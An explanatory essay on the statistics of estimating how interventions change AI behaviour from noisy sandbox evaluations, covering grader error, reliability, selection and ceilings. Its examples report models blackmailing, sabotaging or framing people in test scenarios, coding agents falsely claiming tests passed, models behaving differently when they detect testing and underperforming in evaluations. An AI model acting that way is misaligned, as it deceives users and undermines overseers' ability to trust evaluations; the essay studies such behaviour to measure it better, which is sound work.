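# Estimating how an intervention changes AI behaviour in deployment from noisy sandbox evaluations

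## What a sandbox result is meant to tell us about deployment

A sandbox evaluation tests an AI system in a setting separate from real use. Developers often run one to learn how a change to the system, called the intervention, has altered its behaviour. For example, they may want to know whether a round of safety training has made an assistant less likely to deceive its users, or whether a new model invents sources less often than the old one. The intervention may be further training, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation), a filter on outputs or a swap of the whole model. The developer runs the same tests on the system with and without the intervention, which are the two arms of the comparison. A grader then labels each output as showing the behaviour or not. The grader may be a person or a program, and is now often another language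 model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put the model into fictional scenarios with a motive and an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The scenarios matter because of what they might imply about the model's behaviour in deployment, but neither the 22% nor the 3% is a rate of misbehaviour in deployment.

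Developers could in principle skip the sandbox and compare the arms in real use. If the behaviour is harmful, that means letting the harm happen to count it. It can also be very slow. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and an intervention halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a developer must grade nearly half a million conversations in each arm. A sandbox needs far fewer runs because it concentrates on situations that provoke the behaviour. If the rate there is 10%, then 300 runs contain as many cases as 300,000 ordinary conversations.

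Testing in real settings can take a lot of work even when it poses no danger. *MobileGym* (2026) presents a simulator for AI agents that operate phone apps, and checks its training gains on one real phone. The check covered 59 tasks and left out 189 others on which training had brought no gain in simulation, partly because someone would have had to run them one after another and restore the phone's state by hand.

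In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program can reach. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the word more broadly for a controlled environment with explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping the evidence. They call it an experiment on a proxy of the deployed system. A sandbox score is also a proxy, because it is measured in place of the quantity we want to know. Using a proxy is reasonable if it can be justified. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, complain that people now treat benchmark scores as proxies for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that the relationship holds.

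### The deployment effect

A sandbox result is meant to estimate the deployment effect, which is the change in behaviour that the intervention causes in real use. For product decisions like those at the streaming company Spotify, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) defines this as the average effect that a sufficiently large A/B test would measure. An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns live users to one of two versions.

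*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) has a formal version of the same idea. Let μ(a) be the average outcome if the whole target population used version a of the system. The deployment effect is then

μ(with the intervention) − μ(without it).

The words "if the whole target population used" matter because users who opt for the new model themselves may give it harder work. Simply comparing usage logs would then mix the effect of the model with the effect of who chose it.

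A deployment effect is only well defined for a specific behaviour, population of uses and period. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that tests passed when it never ran them. Its developer might want to know how much an intervention changes the share of paying customers' sessions that contain such a false report in the first three months after release. The answer may be different for long sessions alone. It may also be different in a later period, because users learn what the agent is good for and bring it different work.

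Swapping one language model for another is an intervention whose effect can change sign with the setting. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two worked examples, Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6. Both gaps were too large to attribute to chance. Averaging over the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. More precise measurements would not resolve it, so a developer choosing between the models has to decide which kind of prompt the product will use.

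*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across a wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions while the evidence for a difference across the wider set remains weak. The wider set still consists of questions like those in the test, so accuracy on it does not directly measure behaviour in deployment.

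*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to state what they have left out. If the definition isn't fixed before the test, a developer with ten candidate definitions can settle, perhaps in good faith, on the one that makes the intervention look best.

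### Three ways to state an effect

Suppose the coding agent makes false reports in 10% of sandbox runs without the intervention and in 5% with it. The difference in rates is −5 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 50%. The standardised difference is the difference in rates divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.30 without the intervention and 0.22 with it. The square root of the average of the two variances is 0.26, so the standardised difference is −0.05/0.26, or about −0.19.

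Now suppose that false reports are a hundred times rarer in real use and that the intervention halves them there too.

| Way of stating the effect | Sandbox, 10% to 5% | Real use, 0.1% to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | −5 points | −0.05 points |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Standardised difference | −0.19 | −0.02 |

Someone who applies the sandbox difference in rates to deployment will expect 50 fewer false reports per thousand sessions, but there was only one per thousand before the intervention. The relative reduction is the same in both settings only because the example assumes it. An intervention could instead remove the flagrant cases that sandbox scenarios provoke and leave the milder ones that make up most of the cases in deployment.

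Which form to report depends on the decision. The difference in rates shows how many more or fewer cases to expect for a given amount of use, so it is the one to compare with the cost of an intervention. Ratios are more useful for comparing behaviours that differ greatly in frequency. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) uses ratios for most of its rate comparisons and singles out behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI's models. The standardised difference lets an analyst compare measures on different scales, such as a pass rate and a rating out of 100, but its denominator depends on how noisy the measure is as well as on how the system behaves.

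### Three gaps between the sandbox number and the deployment effect

**Chance.** A rate measured over a finite number of runs varies by chance from one set of runs to the next. With 20 runs in each arm, the difference in the coding example is two false reports against one. With 200 runs in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range that chance leaves plausible, is from about zero to 10 points. With 2,000, it narrows to between 3.4 and 6.6 points. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran each of their scenarios 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models by rate. More runs shrink this gap towards zero, provided that they include new tasks. Repeating the same 50 tasks shows only how the system does on those 50.

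Lynch and colleagues also point out that their error bars cover variation between sets of 20 runs but not errors by the language model that graded the transcripts. Suppose a grader catches 90 of every 100 false reports and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 honest sessions. If an intervention cuts the true rate of false reports from 10% to 5%, the grader will measure a fall from 13.5% to 9.25%. The measured reduction is 4.25 points instead of 5, or 31% instead of 50% in relative terms. More runs would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. As Schultzberg shows, a grader that is equally accurate in both arms only rescales the difference. A grader whose accuracy differs between the arms can distort the difference more, and even reverse its sign.

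The usual error bars leave out this gap. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score on a sample from a safety benchmark, while the wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices. Conventional 95% intervals also contain the right value less often as items are added, because they narrow around a figure that still depends on an arbitrary choice of judge. Correcting this starts with outside evidence, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative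 sample.

Even with unlimited runs and a perfect grader, the sandbox rate can differ from the rate in deployment because the system behaves differently in the two places. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, observe that most pre-release tests take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Williams and colleagues give more specific reasons: test suites may be too narrow to cover everything people do with a model, their prompts are often a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and act accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, in experiments, models have performed worse in evaluations than in other contexts.

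Omissions in the test setting can matter just as much. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot controller that passes a large suite of simulated tests but makes unsafe contact when run on a real robot, because the simulation used an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter. Running more trials in the same simulation would not have fixed either fault.

This gap distorts measured levels of behaviour, but the more serious worry is that it can distort the measured effects of interventions. In the Anthropic work, training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate measures that the training had not imitated. Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. This matched the improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader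 automated assessment. The two interventions therefore had roughly the same effect in one sandbox but different effects on the broader assessment, which was still a test rather than deployment.

### Noise, bias and reliability

Noise is error that varies between repetitions of a measurement and averages out to zero, while bias is error that stays the same in every repetition. Of the three gaps, more runs close only the one due to chance, because only that error varies from run to run. A single grader's leniency is a bias even over a million runs, but much of it averages out across a panel of lenient and strict graders. Before calling an error noise, an analyst therefore has to say what would vary if someone repeated the measurement.

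Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that comes from real differences rather than error. It runs from 0, where the measure is all error, to 1, and it can be lower than people expect. When Li and Ni measured the difficulty of test questions using one wording of the instructions and one order of the answer options, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model they tried. A measure can also be reliable without being correct. A grader meant to detect false reports could flag every output longer than a page, which would make it perfectly consistent but useless for that purpose. Messing therefore treats a judge's correctness as a separate question of validity, which requires outside ground truth to answer.

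Low reliability leads to attenuation, the shrinking of an estimated effect or association towards zero because of measurement error. Suppose a developer has records of many past interventions and wants to know how far sandbox effects predict deployment effects. The true sandbox effects have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), the noise in measuring them adds a variance of 1, and each true point of sandbox improvement goes with half a point in deployment. Then:

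- reliability = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8
- estimated improvement in deployment per sandbox point = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Noise makes the sandbox look like a weaker guide to deployment than it is, but it does not shrink every estimate. If the noise averages to zero within each arm, it makes the estimated difference between the arms less certain without changing its expected value.

A bias that adds the same amount to both arms' rates cancels out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. Suppose a broken tool in the sandbox leads the grader to flag an extra 3 runs in every 100, whichever arm they belong to. The rates come out at 13% and 8% instead of 10% and 5%. Both rates are wrong, but the difference of 5 points is right. The relative reduction is also wrong, at 38% instead of 50%. The correct difference is the main argument for a controlled comparison, even an artificial one. *"LLM Agent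 Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) concedes that a sandbox may omit things present in deployment, and holds that comparing systems requires matched conditions rather than identical runs.

A sandbox can also measure both levels fairly accurately and still misestimate the effect. If the intervention lowers the true rate from 10% to 5% but the sandbox measures 9% and 6%, each level is off by only one point, while the estimated effect is 3 points instead of 5. If the intervention lowered the rate only from 10% to 9%, half-point errors in opposite directions could reduce the estimated effect to zero. Levels can also be accurate by accident. Williams and colleagues note that errors from an unfaithful test environment and errors from unrepresentative conversations can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. If an intervention changes how the system responds to the environment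 or the conversations, the errors may no longer cancel to the same degree, which would bias the estimated effect.

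## Which kinds of measurement error shrink an effect

Random measurement error often pulls an association towards zero, but there are many exceptions, and noise in a continuous outcome may cause no bias at all. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists five myths about measurement error in epidemiology, including the assumption, held by many researchers, that random error always makes an effect look smaller. For a sandbox result, the direction of any bias depends on where the error enters, whether the outcome is a score or a yes-or-no label, and how the developer states the effect.

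### Noise in a continuous score

Suppose a grader rates, from 0 to 100, how accurately a coding agent's closing summary describes its work. In the classical model of measurement error, the recorded score is the true score plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score or the arm. Such error does not change the expected difference between the arms' mean scores.

The spread of the scores does change, because the variance of the errors adds to the variance of the true scores. Reliability is the true scores' share of that total, so

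standard deviation of recorded scores = standard deviation of true scores / √reliability.

A standardised difference is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation of the recorded scores. Noise increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the effect by a factor of √reliability, where reliability is the true scores' share of the recorded variance. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 16 and the errors one of 12. The recorded scores then have a variance of 256 + 144 = 400, so their standard deviation is 20 and their reliability is 256/400 = 0.64. If an intervention raises the average by 8 points, its true standardised effect is 8/16 = 0.50, but the developer will measure 8/20 = 0.40.

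Karvelis and Diaconescu derive this factor for treatment and control groups in *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025), partly to correct published claims that poor reliability doesn't matter when researchers compare groups. Poor reliability also matters to someone who only wants the raw difference. The expected difference is still 8 points, but detecting it with 80% probability now takes about 98 runs per arm instead of 63.

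A standardised effect therefore depends partly on how much grading the developer does. If the developer averages four independent gradings of each summary, the error variance falls from 144 to 36 and the measured effect rises from 0.40 to 0.47, although the agent hasn't changed. One arm may also be noisier than the other, for instance because the intervention produces summaries that are harder to grade consistently. With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, Karvelis and Diaconescu's formula gives a factor of √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / (0.64 + 0.36)), or 0.68, which shrinks the effect from 0.50 to 0.34. The raw difference stays at 8 points as long as the errors average zero in both arms.

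A large standardised effect does not show that a measure is reliable. If the sandbox tasks are so alike that true scores have a standard deviation of only 5, the recorded scores have a standard deviation of 13, and the same 8-point gain gives a standardised effect of 0.62 even though reliability drops to 0.15. Psychologists call a related pattern the reliability paradox, in which tasks that produce robust effects within a group often measure differences between people poorly because people differ so little on them.

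### Noise in a predictor

The same error does more damage in a variable that the developer uses to predict something else. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. Independent error in the predictor leaves the covariance alone and adds to the variance, so

measured slope = covariance / (true variance + error variance) = true slope × reliability.

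In the earlier example of past interventions, noise cut the slope from 0.5 to 0.4. With a quarter as many sandbox runs, the error variance would rise from 1 to 4, equal to the variance of the true effects. Reliability would then fall to 0.5 and the slope to 0.25.

Noise in the deployment estimates widens the scatter around the regression line but doesn't bias its slope. Noise in either set of estimates shrinks the correlation, because both standard deviations are in its denominator. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true squared correlation between sandbox and online effects is 0.6, and the two sets of estimates have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The squared correlation in the launch records is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that took 0.24 as the strength of the link might discard a useful sandbox because the A/B tests were too small.

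The measured slope, though shrunk by noise, can still give the right forecast for deployment. If true effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a measured improvement of 5 points at reliability 0.8 comes, on average, from a true improvement of 4. The developer can multiply 4 by the true slope of 0.5 or 5 by the measured slope of 0.4, and the forecast is 2 points either way. The developer would be wrong to read the measured slope as the effect of a true change, or to apply it to a new sandbox result that is more or less noisy than the old ones.

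*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* points out that the bias can go in any direction when there are several predictors. For example, deployment behaviour might depend on the true sandbox effect with a slope of 1, and not at all on the change in output length. If the true effect and the length change each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the sandbox effect is measured with reliability 0.5, then a regression on the measured effect and length gives them slopes of 0.26 and 0.59. Length looks like the better predictor because it is measured precisely and correlates with the true sandbox effect, which is measured poorly.

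### When the true value scatters around the recorded one

In the classical model, the true value exists first and the recorded value scatters around it. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the recorded value comes first and the true value scatters around it.

A developer might train half of a set of models on data that is nominally 4% safety examples, and the other half on data that is nominally 8%. Random sampling of the training data makes each model's actual share differ a little from the nominal one. If misbehaviour falls by half a point for each extra point of safety data, then

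outcome = constant − 0.5 × actual share = constant − 0.5 × nominal share − 0.5 × scatter.

The scatter is unrelated to the nominal share, so it adds noise without changing the slope. The models in the 4% group average 4% and those in the 8% group average 8%. Average misbehaviour is 2 points lower in the 8% group, so the slope is −0.5. If the actual shares were instead 4% and 8%, and the developer had estimated each model's share from a small sample of the data with an error variance of 1, the error would be classical and the slope would shrink to −0.4.

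Replacing individual values with group averages often produces Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives the example of a radon study that assigned an area's average exposure to people whose own readings were missing. If the averages are exact and exposure varies equally within every area, the substitution does not bias a linear slope. The same applies when an analyst gives every conversation the average difficulty of its topic. The substitution still reduces statistical power, as *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* notes of both kinds of error.

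This protection applies only when the relationship is linear. If misbehaviour vanished abruptly once safety data passed 6%, models with a nominal 5.5% would fall on both sides of the threshold, and averaging them would make a sharp step look like a gentle decline. The protection also doesn't help with the sandbox's estimates. Their error is classical, because an intervention has its true effect before anyone measures it and the estimate scatters around that effect.

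### Graders that mislabel yes-or-no behaviour

Error in a yes-or-no label can't be classical, because its direction depends on the true value. A grader can err only by missing a false report or flagging an honest session. The grader in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.90 (the share of false reports it catches) and a specificity of 0.95 (the share of honest sessions it leaves unflagged). If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, its errors average −0.10 among false reports and +0.05 among honest sessions, which brings the two groups' average labels 0.15 closer together. Mislabelling therefore shrinks a difference in rates, whereas classical error in a numeric score wouldn't bias a difference in means.

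If p is the true rate of the behaviour, the grader reports

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p),

a relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders. Collecting the terms in p gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p.

When the grader is equally accurate in both arms, the constant cancels on subtraction:

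observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

The multiplier here is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result and identifies the multiplier as Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that does worse than chance, which reverses the sign of the measured effect.

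The constant does affect the relative reduction, however, because it stays in the denominator. The table shows how many of 100,000 sessions the grader would flag on average.

| True rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 13.5% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9.25% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 5.085% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 4,998 | 5.043% |

When the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, correct flags halve, but mistaken flags rise slightly because there are more honest sessions to mislabel. The total number of flags therefore falls by 31% instead of 50%. The standardised difference also shrinks, from −0.19 to −0.13.

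When the true rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, correct flags halve again, but they are only 90 of the initial 5,085 flags. The observed rate drops by 0.0425 percentage points, so the same grader makes a halving look like a 0.8% reduction. A developer would need about 4.2 million sessions in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the change, against 47,000 with a perfect grader. More data would eventually reveal a change, but the apparent reduction would still be 0.8%. The developer can recover the true figure by inverting the formula, but this requires knowing the specificity very precisely when the behaviour is this rare.

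### Perfect specificity preserves the relative reduction

If the grader never flags an honest session, the observed rate is sensitivity × p. Sensitivity then cancels when the developer divides one arm's rate by the other's. A fall from 10% to 5% appears as a fall from 9% to 4.5% at a sensitivity of 0.90, and from 2% to 1% at a sensitivity of 0.20. The relative reduction is 50% in both cases, but the difference in rates shrinks from 5 points to 4.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) notes that this result is well known in epidemiology.

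The same source describes how researchers can use this by setting up a screening programme that removes false positives without looking for missed cases. A developer can do the same by having people check every flagged session. In the rare-behaviour example, with 100,000 sessions in each arm, they would read about 10,000 flagged sessions instead of all 200,000. If they removed every mistaken flag, 90 and 45 confirmed cases would remain on average, which is the correct halving. If nobody checks the flags, specificity must reach 99.99%, at these rates and a sensitivity of 0.90, before the halving looks like a reduction of even 45%.

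The best grader may therefore depend on how the developer plans to state the effect. Collot and colleagues compare a judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975 with one whose sensitivity is 0.20 and whose specificity is perfect. They prefer the first because its J is 0.225 rather than 0.20, so it preserves more of the true difference. But if an intervention cut a behaviour from 20% to 10%, their preferred judge would show a fall from 7% to 4.75%, a reduction of 32%, while the judge with perfect specificity would show a fall from 4% to 2%, the correct 50%. A higher J also does not guarantee a more sensitive comparison, since detecting this change would take about 1,710 runs per arm with their preferred judge, whose false positives add noise, and about 1,140 with the other.

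### Accuracy on the tasks that change

The multiplier formula assumes the grader is equally accurate on all tasks, but some outputs are much harder to judge than others. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) analyses the case where accuracy varies by task but, on any given task, does not depend on which version of the system produced the output. Tasks on which both versions behave alike then contribute nothing to the expected difference, so the shrinkage depends on J for the tasks where the versions differ. The grader's average accuracy across all tasks may therefore predict the shrinkage poorly.

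Suppose an intervention stops false reports on 80 of 1,000 tasks and introduces them on 30 others, a true fall of 5 points. If J is 0.85 on every task, the measured fall is 4.25 points. If the tasks that changed are hard to judge and J is 0.50 on them, the measured fall is 2.5 points, even if the grader does far better on the other 890. If J is 0.30 on the 80 tasks that improved and 0.90 on the 30 that got worse, the grader detects a net 24 improvements and 27 deteriorations, so the intervention appears to raise the rate by 0.3 points. A developer who checks the grader only on a random sample of outputs will see few of the tasks that changed, which are the ones that determine the measured effect.

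Arm-dependent error, in which accuracy on the same task also differs between the arms, can distort the effect without any such pattern across tasks.

### How selection enlarges noisy effects

Shrinkage describes the average over many repetitions of a comparison. Van Smeden and colleagues stress that any single dataset may still overestimate the effect by chance. With 100 runs per arm and the imperfect grader, the fall from 10% to 5% has an expected measured size of 4.25 points and a standard error of 4.5 points, so about 43% of such comparisons will show a fall of more than the true 5 points. The reported falls will average about 4.25 points if developers report every comparison, but more if they report only the significant ones.

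*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of error in statistically significant estimates. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. Both depend on power, the probability that a study gives a significant result. At 80% power the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12, but exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

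One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a psychology study that reported a 17-point difference (standard error 8.1 points) in voting preferences between women at different points in the menstrual cycle. They judged from other evidence on elections that the true difference was plausibly 2 points at most. If the true difference is 2 points, the study's power is 6%, significant estimates are on average 9.7 times too large, and 24% of them have the wrong sign.

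The same calculation for the coding agent, treating the estimates as normally distributed, gives these average sizes for the measured effect when the true fall is 5 points:

| Runs per arm | Grader | All results | Significant results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perfect | 5.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 100 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 4.25 points | 11.1 points |
| 2,000 | Perfect | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
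| 2,000 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 4.25 points | 4.3 points |

With 100 runs and a perfect grader, an estimate must reach about 7.3 points to be significant, so every significant result exaggerates the effect. The imperfect grader shrinks the average estimate but raises the significance threshold to 8.8 points, and significant results exaggerate the effect even more. With 2,000 runs, nearly every result is significant, so looking only at significant results barely changes the average, which still understates the effect because of the grader's errors.

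These numbers bear on a dispute about whether measurement error can inflate effects. Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023), a blog post, discusses a 2017 *Science* essay in which Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman argued that error shrinks estimates when noise is low but inflates them when noise is high and results are selected for significance. A later post, Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023), objects that random measurement error still shrinks estimates when the simulations hold it constant. In the coding example, the grader's error shrinks the average of all results, as the objection says. But when a small study reports only significant results, the error raises the reported average from 9.5 to 11.1 points. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone reading a published sandbox result if the developer ran small tests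 and left out the null results.

Picking the best-looking result tends to exaggerate the effect, even without a significance test. A developer might test ten training recipes that each cut false reports by 5 points, comparing each with its own control, with 100 runs per arm and a perfect grader. The best-looking recipe would show a cut of about 10.7 points on average, though it is no better than the others. A new estimate from fresh runs would average 5 points.

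The developer cannot check for exaggeration by putting the measured effect into the power calculation. For a significant result of 9 points with a standard error of 3.7, that calculation gives 68% power, but if the true effect is 5 points, the test has only 27% power. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend basing the assumed effect on evidence from outside the study and trying a range of plausible values. There may be little outside evidence for a new kind of intervention, and the range should then be wide.

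### Floors and ceilings

An intervention's measured effect can shrink when scores are near the end of the scale. Suppose the quality of an agent's summaries is normally distributed across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an intervention adds 5 points to the quality of every summary. The recorded score can't exceed 100, however good the summary is. If average quality starts at 70, the average score rises by almost exactly 5 points. If it starts at 95, the average score rises by 3, and if it starts at 100, by 2. A more consistent grader or more runs wouldn't restore the missing points, but harder tasks or a longer scale could.

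Rates have the same problem at both ends. Take an intervention that halves the odds of misbehaviour, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

| Rate without the intervention | Rate with it | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | −1.0 points | 1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 points | 33% |
| 10% | 5.3% | −4.7 points | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | −0.05 points | 50% |

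If a scenario is so provocative that the model nearly always misbehaves, the intervention will look useless whether its effect is measured as a difference in rates or as a relative reduction. Near the floor, where misbehaviour is rare, the relative reduction is preserved but the difference becomes too small to detect. If neither arm misbehaves in 200 runs each, the estimated difference is zero, but each true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Two strong interventions that both reach the floor will also look equally good, even if one is ten times better. Schultzberg notes that a quality ceiling breaks the assumption of a constant exchange rate between sandbox and online effects, so a relationship learned in the middle of the scale can fail near its ends.

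Compression can reverse the sign of an effect when some tasks improve and others get worse, but not when every task moves in the same direction. Suppose quality rises by 10 points on half the tasks and falls by 4 on the other half, for a true average gain of 3 points. If the tasks that improve already score the maximum of 100, the sandbox can't record their gains and shows an average loss of 2 points.

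### Direction of bias by type of error

The directions describe the average over all comparisons, except in rows about selection. The rows on equally accurate graders assume the grader does better than guessing.

| Type of error | Effect measure | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in a continuous outcome | Difference in means | None |
| Independent noise in a continuous outcome | Standardised difference | Shrinks, by √reliability |
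| Independent noise in a continuous outcome | Slope on an accurate predictor | None |
| Independent noise in the only predictor | Linear slope | Shrinks, by reliability |
| Independent noise in predictor and outcome | Correlation | Shrinks, by the square root of the product of the reliabilities |
| Independent noise in one of several predictors | Slope on the noisy predictor | Shrinks |
| Independent noise in one of several predictors | Slopes on other predictors correlated with it | Either direction |
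| Berkson error in a predictor | Linear slope | None |
| Grader equally accurate in both arms and on all tasks | Difference in rates | Shrinks, by sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
| The same, with imperfect specificity | Relative reduction | Shrinks, almost to zero for rare behaviour |
| The same, with perfect specificity | Relative reduction | None |
| Grader accuracy that varies across tasks | Difference in rates | Usually shrinks; can enlarge or reverse |
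| Grader accuracy that differs between arms | Difference in rates or relative reduction | Either direction |
| Reporting only significant results | Difference in means or rates | Enlarges when power is low; sometimes reverses |
| Floor or ceiling | Difference in means or rates | Usually shrinks; can reverse if tasks move in different directions |

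## Measuring the noise and correcting for it

A developer who runs the same scenario again learns how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance, but not how much the result would change with other scenarios, a reworded prompt or a different grader.

### Splitting the variance of an estimated effect

Suppose both arms go through the same scenarios and face the same graders. The difficulty of a scenario and the general leniency of a grader then cancel when the developer subtracts one arm's score from the other's. What remains is the amount by which the measured effect itself differs between scenarios, wordings and graders, plus the noise between reruns. If these sources act separately,

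variance of the estimated effect = V(scenario)/S + V(wording)/W + V(grader)/G + V(rerun)/N

where S, W and G are the numbers of scenarios, wordings and graders, and N is the number of runs in each arm. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for tests that language models grade. More reruns shrink only the last term.

The variance between runs of the same scenario gives V(rerun). The variance of the measured effects across scenarios is V(scenario) plus the rerun noise left in each scenario's average, so the developer subtracts that noise to get V(scenario).

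Data in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) show how much this can matter. The paper tested three versions of the model Mistral-Large in ten scenarios, each with a chance to authorise a harmful act, and ran each version 240 times per scenario. The version labelled SA authorised the act in 82.9% of runs and the version labelled Helpful in 78.2%, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. In individual scenarios the difference ranged from −16.7 to +29.2 points. In squared percentage points:

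- variance of the ten measured differences = 181
- rerun noise left in each difference = about 11
- V(scenario) = 181 − 11 = 170

If the developer counts only rerun noise, the standard error of the average is √(11/10), or 1.0 point, and the 95% interval is 2.7 to 6.7 points. If the ten scenarios are a sample from a larger set, the standard error is √(181/10), or 4.3 points, and the interval is −4.9 to 14.3 points. The developer can conclude that the two versions differ on these ten scenarios, but can't tell which would misbehave more on other scenarios of the same kind.

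The same 2,400 runs per version, spread over 240 such scenarios, would have given a standard error of about 1.3 points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that a fixed number of runs should be spread over as many different tasks as possible, with reruns added only when the tasks run out. This assumes that a new scenario takes no more effort than a rerun, which is often false for scenarios that someone has to write by hand.

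### How large each source is

Differences between scenarios can account for most of the variance in a single arm's score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored from an answer key without a grader, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance of the average score to differences between questions and 2.7% to prompt wording. Much of the question variance cancels when two models are compared, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Evan Miller described the split between question noise and rerun noise for language models in 2024, and Wang (2025) measured it across more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When both models answered the same questions, rerun noise was usually larger than question noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the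 analyst ignores the pairing and runs each problem once. With pairing and averaged reruns, 2 to 4 points are enough.

The Mistral-Large data fit this pattern. With one run per version, the rerun variance of a scenario's difference is about 2,590, or 15 times V(scenario). Reruns therefore help a lot at first, but after about 15 per scenario, most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of scenarios.

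Agents that work through many steps can vary a lot between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 bug-fixing tasks. Each agent configuration went through the whole set ten times, and its best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most probable next token. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the resulting power analysis: about 9 passes through the tasks to detect a gain of 2 points, and about 36 for a gain of 1 point. A standard deviation of 1.5 points per pass gives the same answers for 80% power:

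passes per arm = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / gain)²

Some tests vary much less between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs per benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The largest variation, a standard deviation of 3.1 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions.

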